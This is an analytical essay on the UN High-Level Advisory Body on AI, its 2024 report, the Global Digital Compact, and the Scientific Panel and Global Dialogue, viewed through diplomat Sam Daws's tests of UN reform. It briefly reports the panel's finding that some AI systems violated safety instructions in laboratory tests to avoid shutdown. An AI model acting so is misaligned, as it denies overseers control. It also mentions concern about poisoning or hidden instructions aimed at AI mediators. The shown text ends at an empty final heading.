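# Sam Daws on the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI and Its Final Report

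## Sam Daws, the Advisory Body and the route from recommendation to UN institution

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 experts, to advise on the international governance of AI. It published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024, with seven recommendations. Three days later UN member states included some of these recommendations in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement they adopted on digital cooperation.

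Sam Daws, a former UN and British official, advises Oxford researchers on multilateral diplomacy, in which many governments have to agree on one text. Much of his career has involved judging whether governments will authorise, fund, staff and use a proposed UN institution, and readers of the final report have to make the same judgement. "Feasible", which is not Daws's term, is used here to mean able to win a mandate (a decision by member states that authorises a UN body and defines what it may do), money, competent staff and the participation of the states that matter.

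### Daws's career in and around the UN

From 2000 to 2003 Daws was First Officer to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan in New York. He later worked in the British Cabinet Office, where he supported the Prime Minister as co-chair of a UN panel to help shape the Sustainable Development Goals, governments' development targets for 2030. That work is directly relevant to the Advisory Body because the panel's ideas also had to pass from a high-level group into a text that governments negotiated. The page *Sam Daws*, from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, says his research interests include the Global Digital Compact and how UN high-level panels build consensus. His books include *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, written with Loraine Sievers, and *The Oxford Handbook on the United Nations*, edited with Thomas G. Weiss. The department's list of his selected publications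 includes no study of the final report.

He is now Senior Advisor to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. According to the Oxford Martin School's profile, *Sam Daws*, he is mapping AI initiatives at the UN, in regional organisations and in "mini-lateral" groups (small clubs of states such as the G7), and looking for areas where their policies could align. He has also advised the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, and advises DiploAI, a company that uses AI to analyse regulation for manufacturers. In 2025 Wenzhou Business College in China made him an honorary professor for his contribution to understanding between China and the West on AI governance.

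### How the Advisory Body worked

Guterres had suggested such a group in 2020, in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. He convened it on his own authority for twelve months from 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Under its terms of reference, he chose the members from nominations by member states and a public call, seeking balance by gender, age, region and expertise. Donors paid for the work outside the regular UN budget. A small secretariat was based in the office of his Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, who was also a member of the body.

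The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, in slides also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, counted more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, while the UN's press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), reported over 2,000 nominations. Both figures may be right if some people were nominated more than once. The 39 members chosen came from 33 countries. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister of state for digitalisation, and James Manyika of Google co-chaired the body. All members served in a personal capacity, so their agreement committed no government or company, and the final report is a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full.

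The members delivered an interim report in under two months, then spent the first half of 2024 consulting. The Advisory Body counted 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, over 250 written submissions, and more than 40 meetings with governments, UN entities and others. Its engagements reached the major powers and included a Moscow diplomatic institute, a visit to China, a trip to Silicon Valley and a presentation to the US government's National AI Advisory Committee. A poll on AI risks drew 348 experts from 68 countries, but the sample was narrower than those figures suggest. The organisers built the invitation list from their own networks, and half the respondents were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group. Americans made up 21% of respondents and Chinese 4%.

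### The diagnosis: who is missing

The case for a UN role rests largely on one count. The Advisory Body took seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 member states belonged to each:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, and of the G20
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI
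- a G7 ministers' statement
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul

Seven states belonged to all of them and 118 to none. Forty-eight of the 118 were in Africa, 44 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 in Latin America and the Caribbean and one in Eastern Europe. Every state in the Western group belonged to at least one.

The figure of seven states deserves less weight than the figure of 118. The seven are the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and because the sample includes a G7 statement, no other state could have been party to every initiative in it. The figure of 118 depends much less on the choice of sample, although the count leaves out regional agreements and UN texts such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The Advisory Body added in its slides that nine of the world's top 60 AI nations were among the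 118. Besides the gap in representation, it described a lack of coordination between existing initiatives, both inside and outside the UN system, and said that too few commitments led to anything in practice.

### From seven functions to seven institutions

Guterres's terms of reference allowed the second report to make detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". The interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), put off the choice of institution and first listed seven functions that a body or network of bodies should perform. It ranked them by institutional "hardness", roughly the amount of authority each would need over states and companies. The softest was regular scientific assessment, followed by making different countries' rules compatible, harmonising standards, helping countries to develop and use AI, and sharing talent, computing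 power and data. The hardest were risk monitoring with emergency response, and compliance with binding norms.

A table in the interim report divided these functions into fifteen smaller ones, with an estimate of how long each would take to set up. Scientific assessment and the convening of governments would take 6 to 12 months, capacity-building and standard-setting 12 to 24, the negotiation of norms 24 to 36, and enforcement, emergency response or verification 36.

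By September 2024 the Advisory Body had dropped monitoring and enforcement from its proposals. It reported feedback that these would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for such obligations. Member states had also shown little interest in an expensive new organisation, so the Advisory Body considered "what could realistically be achieved within a year" and designed a coordinating office instead of an agency. It proposed a panel for scientific assessment, a dialogue for work on compatible rules, a network and a fund for sharing benefits, and a data framework in response to requests for practical work on data. It reduced incident reporting to a topic that governments could raise voluntarily in the dialogue. Under its earlier timetable, capacity-building and standards would have taken more than a year.

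The seven recommendations were:

1. A scientific panel of volunteer experts would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, with quarterly digests and occasional reports on new dangers.
2. A policy dialogue would bring governments and other stakeholders together twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings.
3. An AI standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, and identify gaps.
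4. A capacity network would link UN-affiliated centres offering training, computing power and data.
5. A global fund would pool public and private contributions for countries that cannot obtain the means to use and develop AI.
6. A global AI data framework would set out common definitions, standards on the origin of training data, and model agreements for sharing it.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, would support the other six and coordinate the UN's work.

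Global Partners Digital, in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), objected to the change of direction. The organisation, which works on human rights in digital policy and had supported the members during their year, argued that the interim report's premise of "form follows function" had given way to mechanisms for filling gaps in existing arrangements, and that these might attract too little support to have much effect among so many other initiatives. Its account of the change seems right. Whether the change was a mistake depends on what governments would have accepted, and the main evidence on that is the Advisory Body's summary of its own consultations, in which some participants asked for an entity with "muscle and teeth". The members left the agency open as a later option, and gave uncontrollable AI systems as one possible reason to reconsider it.

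### The expert report and the negotiated text

An expert report is not binding, so a recommendation has to be included in a text that governments negotiate and then receive a mandate from the General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN member states has one vote. After that it needs money, appointments and a first piece of work. The panel and the dialogue have gone through all these steps, and their history shows who can stop a proposal at each one.

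The Secretary-General has most of the power at the start because he decides whether to convene a group and whom to appoint. Donors can decline to fund it, and the members can drop an idea, as they did with the agency. The Secretary-General's influence depends on who holds the post. Guterres is stepping down after ten years, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, call the choice of his successor critical.

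Governments hold the power in negotiations. Diplomats often close a UN text by "silence procedure", in which the chairs circulate a draft that stands as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. One government can therefore reopen a draft and extract changes. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, more than ten states broke silence on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. Russia then tabled a late amendment to the Pact for the Future, the broader agreement to which the Compact is an annex, with Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria as sponsors. This small group could not prevent member states from adopting both texts on 22 September 2024.

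The final report came out when the negotiations were nearly over, so it probably had little direct effect on the wording. The Advisory Body's influence must have come mostly from its interim report and briefings to member states earlier in the year.

Governments accepted two of the seven recommendations in principle. In paragraph 56 of the adopted Compact, which the Advisory Body reproduced in its slides, they committed to establishing a scientific panel "with balanced geographic representation" and starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They did not commit to the twice-yearly schedule; the dialogue would take place alongside existing UN meetings.

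Governments adopted three recommendations in weaker form. Instead of creating a global fund, they asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, taking the Advisory Body's proposal into account. They also asked him to propose an office that would absorb the existing office of the Envoy on Technology and coordinate digital matters across the UN. This was a wider and vaguer role than the final report proposed for the AI office. In place of the standards exchange, governments only called on standards organisations to work together.

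The Compact left out two institutions that the Advisory Body had proposed, the capacity network and the data framework. Governments did promise to cooperate on representative, high-quality data sets, and other passages in the Compact cover data governance.

The adopted text contains the request for an AI office proposal, but press accounts from that week can mislead on this point. Ermert wrote *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform* from a draft while negotiators were still meeting, counted the office among four recommendations missing from that draft, and commented that it probably went too far for some member states.

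### From mandate to first work

The Compact settled that there should be a panel and a dialogue but left nearly everything else about them open. Global Partners Digital explained that the General Assembly would appoint two co-facilitators, diplomats who run a negotiation on behalf of the other members, to work out the details. The timetable on the United Nations' page *Pacto Digital Global* starts with an informal consultation on the panel on 17 January 2025, and outside organisations could send in proposals for three weeks in February. On 26 August 2025, eleven months after the Compact, the Assembly passed resolution 79/325, the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue. The UN General Assembly's record shows that it adopted the resolution without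 a vote.

No state has a veto in the Assembly, and most questions need only a simple majority of those voting. A minority can delay a mandate or bargain for a weaker one, especially when the sponsors want consensus, but it cannot block a mandate that most governments support. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, made a similar point at a UN summit on AI in July 2026, saying, "The UN is always the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

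A new body needs funding as well as a mandate. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly approves the regular budget by a two-thirds majority, so a body funded from it needs support from more states than the mandate alone requires. If the body relies on voluntary contributions, each donor decides whether to give, and the mandate can go unused if nobody contributes.

The vote on appointments gave the United States its clearest chance to object to the Scientific Panel. Cheney (2026), writing for the news site Devex, reported that the UN appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

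The first work followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, when governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met for the first Global Dialogue, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) noted that the Scientific Panel's co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, introduced the panel's first report there. At this last step, a state or company can do damage without a vote by staying away or withholding information. The Advisory Body had seen part of the problem in 2023, when it wrote that scientific assessment should include arrangements with companies on access to information. Chatham House places most of the world's advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability in the United States and China, so an American refusal to cooperate would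 hurt the panel far more than the American vote against its members did.

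## How Daws judges what the UN can achieve on AI

Daws does not appear to have published a judgment on the Advisory Body's individual recommendations, though he has commented on its work in passing. Several years before the final report, he wrote about why governments adopt some UN reforms and ignore others. Those writings contain tests that anyone can apply to the report.

### His comments on the Advisory Body's work

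The Oxford Department of International Development advertised a seminar by Daws at Nuffield College on 5 June 2024 about multilateral institutions and the UN negotiations on AI then under way. The final report came out three months later, so he could not have assessed it there.

His clearest remark came that December in Riyadh, at a workshop of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting open to governments, companies and civil society. The workshop was about "interoperability", meaning ways for different countries' AI laws and standards to work together. According to the captions in IGF's *WS97 Interoperability of AI Governance* (2024), he proposed to "consciously use the four tracks" coming out of the Compact and the Advisory Body for early exchanges between countries. He mentioned dialogue, scientific exchange and capacity-building. In this remark, he did not address whether any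 of the new processes would get money or staff.

His reason was that once a region has negotiated a common position at the UN, other groups find it very hard to change, and national laws cause similar trouble. Diplomats who know other groups' main concerns while they are still drafting can often adjust the wording and keep the substance. He also recommended forums with members from several regions, such as the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation and a digital forum of small states led by Singapore. By this reasoning, the Global Dialogue could be useful even if it produced no rules, provided that officials heard objections before their governments legislated. It came too late for the European Union, whose AI Act had become law that summer. Digital Watch's *WS #97 Interoperability of AI Governance* notes that the discussion grew more urgent when the speakers turned to whether the UN could keep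 pace with AI.

Earlier the same week, Daws had given a talk on AI's environmental costs. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #172 Major challenges and gaps in intelligent society governance* (2024) reports that he began with the UN Environment Programme's existing recommendations and the work of standards bodies on measuring emissions. He credited industry with large gains in efficiency. Data centres' energy use grew by 6% between 2010 and 2020, while their workloads grew by 550%. AI's total consumption still kept rising, which Daws attributed to the Jevons paradox, the tendency of people to use more of a resource when efficiency makes it cheaper. At the workshop, he added that companies may regard their energy data as commercially sensitive, and called for a framework to make industry more transparent.

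### Lessons from earlier reforms

In 2019 Together First, a coalition of more than 150 NGOs, commissioned Daws to identify the obstacles to earlier reforms and how to overcome them. According to UNA-UK (2019), the United Nations Association that provided the coalition's secretariat, Together First wanted a "global to-do list" to present to world leaders ahead of the UN's 75th anniversary summit. Daws's ten lessons appeared in the coalition's *How to save the world* (2019). He wrote them for campaigners deciding what to support. He illustrated them with past cases but did not systematically compare failed reforms with successful ones, so the lessons amount to an experienced official's rules of thumb.

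Daws's central lesson is that governments rarely lack plans. On climate change, for example, states already had the Paris Agreement but lacked the ambition to carry it out. Daws thought a replacement framework would be counterproductive. He argues that a good proposal identifies what is blocking progress and includes a way past it, such as winning over key states.

He described new technologies as a harder case. No comprehensive framework covered them, because many of the risks were new, the technology kept changing and much of it had military uses. On cyber security, all five permanent members of the Security Council had joined UN expert talks, which produced a norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. But the norm was non-binding, and China, Russia and NATO continued to develop offensive capabilities. Powerful states joining a UN process is therefore weak evidence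 that they will accept limits.

Daws also advised reformers to build on texts and institutions that governments already accept. He wrote that "big bang" proposals with no path to adoption "will stay on the shelf". He pointed to the General Assembly's resolution on drug-resistant infections, which drew on resolutions that the UN's health and food agencies and the world animal health organisation had passed. Negotiators prefer wording that governments have agreed elsewhere, and Daws suggested building on existing resolutions in the same way to address the risks of new technology. He expected that attempts to replace existing institutions would produce something worse, because cooperation between states was deteriorating.

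More radical ideas were still useful in a crisis, when governments turn to whatever proposals are already available. Daws thought research units were better placed than campaigns to keep such ideas alive. The Advisory Body treated an international AI agency roughly this way, as an option to reconsider if the risks grew.

According to Together First, Daws cites the Brahimi panel on UN peacekeeping, which insisted that mandates must match resources. Two of his cases show the difference funding makes. In 2011 the World Health Organization's members adopted a framework for sharing influenza virus samples and the benefits that came from them. Daws called it a breakthrough but noted that it had not raised enough money for full implementation. The member states of the chemical weapons watchdog, by contrast, gave its head both a mandate to identify who had carried out attacks in Syria and a budget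 to match. Daws also found that states dislike paying for strategic planning and analysis, because it gives them few immediate results to show taxpayers and an independent analyst may criticise the governments that pay for it.

Daws regarded the publication of a high-level panel's report as only the half-way point, because the members or their allies then need at least as long again to get the proposals past political and institutional hurdles. The Advisory Body fits this rule closely. It worked for nearly eleven months before publishing its final report, and the General Assembly took a little over eleven more to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. But the group's term ended about five weeks after publication, so members who wanted to promote the report after that had to do so as individuals.

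A panel can also have a lasting effect through an idea. Daws's examples were the Brundtland commission, which popularised "sustainable development", and the commission that coined "the responsibility to protect".

His last lesson was that coalitions of campaigners, sympathetic governments and UN officials can change what is politically possible. He cited the campaigns for the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines and for the International Criminal Court. These cases support a narrower conclusion, because both campaigns won a treaty but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A coalition could similarly win a mandate for a UN body on AI without getting the countries with most of the computing power to take part.

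In *Rebuilding trust is central to the UN's future*, Daws (2021) gave more weight to mistrust between rich and poor countries. African governments were frustrated by broken promises on climate finance and the slow delivery of Covid-19 vaccines. Developing countries were also wary of giving the Secretary-General a larger role in partnerships with business, fearing that private money would distract from what rich states had promised on aid, trade and debt. Daws saw two remedies. One was to let developing countries lead, as Jamaica's ambassador had done with Canada's in a group on development finance. The other was to set up partnerships outside the UN, as the Vaccine Alliance had been, and link them to the UN once they had benefited both rich and poor countries.

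In the same article, Daws notes that a monitoring board created by the World Bank and the World Health Organization predicted a pandemic in September 2019. He concluded that prevention depends on incentives for early action as well as on warnings. This also applies to the Scientific Panel, which can publish warnings but cannot give governments incentives to act on them.

### Applying the tests to the AI office

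Daws has published no assessment of the AI office. This section applies his tests to the office as proposed in September 2024, but the answers are not his.

Daws requires a proposal to remove a known blockage, and a central office would only partly meet that requirement. It would directly address the poor coordination that the Advisory Body had found among UN bodies working on AI, but it would do much less about conflicts of interest between states or some countries' lack of computing power.

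The AI office does best when judged by Daws's advice to build on what exists, because it could take over the existing office of the Envoy on Technology. The Envoy sat on the Advisory Body and so was likely to champion the idea inside the Secretariat, but also had a stake in it. Digital Watch lists the Envoy's role in international cooperation among Daws's points from December 2024, so he evidently saw some value in the Envoy's work, but that doesn't mean he endorsed a new AI office.

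Daws stressed that no hierarchy lets global organisations dictate to regional bodies or states. Much the same is true within the UN system, where UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, have their own governing bodies and budgets. An office in New York could bring these agencies together and try to persuade them, but it could not give them orders.

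In September 2024 the office had no budget or posts of its own. Daws's point about states' reluctance to fund analysis applies here, since good coordination is hard to show to taxpayers. The final report's division of labour would help a little, because volunteer experts on a separate panel would make the scientific judgements, so governments would not be paying the office to criticise them.

Under the final report, the office would report to the Secretary-General and support a fund that mixed public and private money. This combination was awkward for building trust because it is close to the arrangement that Daws said developing countries feared. Joint sponsorship by a developing and a developed country, on the Jamaican and Canadian model, might have reassured them.

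Together, the tests favour a modest office that absorbs existing staff and count against one that tries to direct the UN's AI work from the centre. The wider digital role that governments asked for in the Compact makes a small budget more of a problem.

### China, Asia and the existing "roadmap"

In April 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published a video interview with Daws. According to the summary in CGTN's *A roadmap for AI governance, starting in Asia?* (2026), he said that AI governance is challenging but that a roadmap already exists, with Asia and China as the key to a breakthrough. The summary does not identify the roadmap or give his reasons. The wording is CGTN's, and the broadcaster has an obvious interest in placing China at the centre.

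Both points are nevertheless consistent with his earlier work. In 2019 he argued that most global risks already had agreed roadmaps. In 2021 he urged Guterres to look for practical cooperation between China and the West on health, food security and climate, while developing norms to manage their competition in AI. Robot Today's account of a discussion at Renmin University takes its title, *China Can Make Special Contributions in the Next Decade*, from his remarks on AI and robotics. At the same discussion, he called for countries to work together on technological development.

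Daws has not argued for a separate Chinese-led system. At the 2024 workshop he listed American export controls on advanced chips and China's retaliation among the obstacles to cooperation. He also warned against AI systems dividing into closed cultural blocs. His example was an alliance that Vladimir Putin had announced that week among the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. In February 2026 he spoke from the audience at a summit in India. According to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), he asked how the AI tools used in negotiations could reflect the world's different societies, and how to protect an AI mediator from people who tamper with its training data or feed it hidden instructions.

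Work with Asian governments could help the UN by bringing more countries and more expertise into its processes, but it would not bring in the United States. The United States, not China, was the major power holding out on the appointments to the Scientific Panel.

### Two critics of the final report

Global Partners Digital and Scott Timcke, a researcher at the African think tank Research ICT Africa, both published assessments within two weeks of the final report. Neither discusses Daws, so any disagreement can only be inferred by comparing their arguments with his.

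Daws differs most sharply from Global Partners Digital over gradual reform. The organisation objected to the final report's focus on filling gaps and called it more of a "plug-in" than an ambitious intervention. Daws, by contrast, thought that proposals to add to existing arrangements were the most likely to survive.

Daws and Global Partners Digital would probably also disagree about the order of work. Global Partners Digital wanted the UN to build its capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards before widening access to AI, and it wanted human rights standards at the centre. Daws's account of mistrust between rich and poor countries suggests offering poorer states some benefit early, and at the 2024 workshop he included capacity-building among the tracks to use from the start. His order looks easier to achieve, because Global Partners Digital's plan would have begun with risk monitoring,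 which the Advisory Body had already dropped from its proposals.

Daws and Global Partners Digital are closer on the AI office. Global Partners Digital objected that the final report placed most of the new work in a single office, probably in New York. Until then, many UN bodies and forums had shared digital policy, which the organisation valued because it gave outside groups several ways to be heard. Daws described global governance as overlapping networks with no centre, and he wanted reformers to work with that structure.

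Timcke (2024), in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's “Governing AI for Humanity”*, began with fairness, drawing on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who described a sacrifice small enough that the rich could not reasonably refuse it and one too large for the poor to reasonably demand. Timcke thought that the final report paid too little attention to who owns and controls data centres, and to how capital shapes who benefits from AI. He found that it gave less prominence to the concentration of power in the industry than the first draft had, and that redistribution was still a distant prospect.

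He also called leaving out weapons a significant error. Daws would probably have kept the issue separate. In 2019 he noted that governments were already discussing autonomous weapons in a UN expert group, and he recommended helping the existing campaign for a treaty.

Daws shared much of Timcke's concern about inequality, which he listed among the conditions that make global risks worse. But he expected anyone proposing a sharp change of course to explain how they would win political support for it, and Timcke's article does not do this. Timcke also overstated his case when he found no concerted effort to direct investment to poorer countries, because the final report did propose a global fund. Still, the Compact's weaker wording on the fund supports Timcke's pessimism, since rich countries did not commit even to the modest sacrifice the Advisory Body had proposed.

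## The scientific panel and the policy dialogue

Governments accepted the panel and the dialogue in the Compact partly because both would cost rich countries far less than the global fund and neither would bind anyone. Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on the details. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, the Advisory Body's former research lead, calls the process "arduous" in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly dropped the quarterly digests that the Advisory Body had wanted, halved the number of dialogue meetings and restricted the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI.

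| | Final report (September 2024) | Resolution 79/325 (August 2025) | Practice by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: members | Volunteer experts; no number in the recommendation | 40 experts, at most two of one nationality or affiliation | 40 experts from 37 countries |
| Panel: selection and term | Not in the recommendation | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly appoints, for three years | Terms run from February 2026 to February 2029 |
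| Panel: outputs | Yearly report, quarterly digests, ad hoc reports on new risks | Yearly report, optional thematic briefs | Preliminary report in July 2026; three briefs planned |
| Dialogue: meetings | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days | Geneva in July 2026; New York due in May 2027 |
| Dialogue: outcome | Shared practices, common understandings, voluntary incident reports | Co-chairs' summary; "common understandings" after the second session | 18-page summary |
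| Power over policy | Advice and discussion only | Advice and discussion only | No recommendations from the panel, no commitments from the Dialogue |

### Who should control the panel

A scientific body that advises governments needs both credibility and political support, and the two can conflict. Other scientists have less reason to trust findings that governments can edit, but governments may ignore work they had no part in. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists assess the evidence, while governments help to set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes that IPCC assessments take six to seven years, while the AI panel has to report every year.

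The first draft of the resolution, dated 19 March 2025, had two tiers. The Secretary-General would appoint a committee of 20 experts, and the General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40 people serving in a personal capacity. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested changes to that draft in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Their paper came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which Daws advises. They thanked him and four other people for feedback, but this does not show that he endorsed the proposal.

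Morse and her co-authors wanted to separate the science from the politics more clearly. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people, with no current ties to industry or government, would write the yearly report. It would draw on four working groups, covering AI's capabilities and risks, its economic and social effects, access to it, and its uses for sustainable development. The advisory committee would become a council of 40 member states, with power to approve the choice of experts and the finished report. They modelled this council on the governing bodies of the UN's nuclear and civil aviation agencies, where elected states oversee technical work.

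Under this plan, the experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. With all 40 states voting, an amendment would need 27 votes, so a major power could not rewrite a finding with only a few allies. Any state that disagreed could add a footnote of dissent, much as states attach reservations to a treaty. Morse and colleagues preferred this to the IPCC's consensus rule because a yearly report leaves little time for bargaining. But the council would also need a two-thirds vote to approve the whole report. Fourteen states could therefore block approval and use that threat to bargain over passages they lacked the votes to amend.

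Instead of either version, governments created a single panel of 40 experts, with no council above it, and gave states no vote on the text of its reports. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a bigger say in nominations. Rich countries "fervently opposed" any such channel and largely got their way. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed that the bloc had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, warned that nobody should mistake the group's flexibility for a compromise on its priorities. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

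Governments kept some influence over the panel's membership. The Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to their nominations, and the Assembly had the final vote. The panel's co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, also brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its members' views.

Oweke's more serious complaint is that governments, unable to agree on detailed principles for the panel, passed a vague resolution that did not explain who would write the panel's rules of procedure. Member states decide the IPCC's rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decision-making, but the AI panel's leaders had to work out their own while producing a first report within months.

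### The appointments and the American objection

The Secretary-General's open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed his 40 candidates by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining and the other 72 member states not voting.

The United States had asked for the recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the US representative, who called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.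 Paraguay cast the only other vote against, and the UN's meeting summary records no explanation from its delegation.

The American complaint about regulation is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which forbids the panel to prescribe policy and gives the Dialogue no power to make rules. The United States also let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, although at the same meeting it insisted on a vote on a text about the Commonwealth of Independent States. Few governments sided with the United States in February. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Two American computer scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, have seats on the panel.

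Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing his role at a leading state-owned bank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Andrei Neznamov as a managing director at Sberbank. The United Kingdom urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

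### The preliminary report

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. At a briefing that day at the United Nations, Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half, with figures through May.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI's capabilities were improving faster than governments and scientists could measure or govern them. It cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete had doubled every four to seven months. More than a billion people were using conversational AI every week, but adoption was far lower in poorer countries. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess the most capable models.

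The panel's examples of benefits included AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and tools that help radiologists detect breast cancer earlier. The harms it described included the growing circulation of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs whether or not they were accurate. It also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that act towards a goal with little supervision, would follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, some AI systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

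Governments need evidence before they regulate, but AI develops so quickly that good evidence may arrive too late. The panel calls this an "evidence dilemma", and it is the finding most directly relevant to governments. The panel's mandate makes the dilemma worse because it only allows the panel to synthesise existing research.

Little of this would have been new to specialists. The report matters more for who agreed to it, since the advisory body's members include Chinese, American, Russian and Iranian nationals. Ressa called the findings "the minimum we all agree on".

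A journalist at the briefing asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. The resolution would not have allowed such a recommendation anyway. Ressa argued that this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. The drawback is that the panel can describe a gap in oversight but must let governments decide how to fill it.

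### Is the panel independent?

A week after the release, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown its independence from either industry or states. Virginia Dignum had served on the Advisory Body, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of a UN panel.

Their strongest evidence concerns money and personal interests. The preliminary report named four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It did not give the amounts or any conditions attached, and it included no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues argued that outsiders could not check whether anyone had captured the panel, though they did not say that anyone had.

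The resolution only partly deals with this. It requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and to keep doing so after appointment, but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Governments were firmer about donations, asking for contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency". A list of donors that omits the amounts is not fully transparent in the ordinary sense.

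The resolution also bars UN employees from the panel but not company employees. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The UN's list includes people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The Oxford proposal would have kept all four off its expert committee, along with Neznamov, and consulted companies through a separate industry council. The proposal accepted that people in industry know things about AI that outsiders cannot easily learn. That is a reasonable argument for having some industry employees on the panel, but it also strengthens the case for publishing their interests.

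The closest thing to a reply is the United Nations' FAQ, which predates the article. In it, the UN says that members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This largely answers the critics' question about whether governments could filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries, which they approve line by line. It does not settle the question about industry, because the disclosures are confidential and outsiders cannot check them.

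The secretariat is a smaller problem. Oweke reports that governments were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) run it and wanted to draw on the wider UN system. In practice, ODET coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. Tucker and his co-authors want a clear firewall between ODET and the panel's scientific work, because ODET has its own policy mandate.

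The critics also objected that the report smoothed over disagreements, although the panel describes documenting them as part of its job. Ressa's account supports this objection. She said that with 40 scientists who have to agree, "you build toward the center". That makes the warnings more credible, because cautious members accepted them, but readers cannot see what the members argued about. The critics also said the panel relied heavily on developers' data despite warning that developers often assess their own systems.

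Tucker and colleagues proposed that the panel publish its methods, its deliberations and any minority views, all of which it could do without a new mandate. They also called for a standing conflict-of-interest committee and pooled funding, which would need help from member states and the Secretariat.

### What the Geneva dialogue produced

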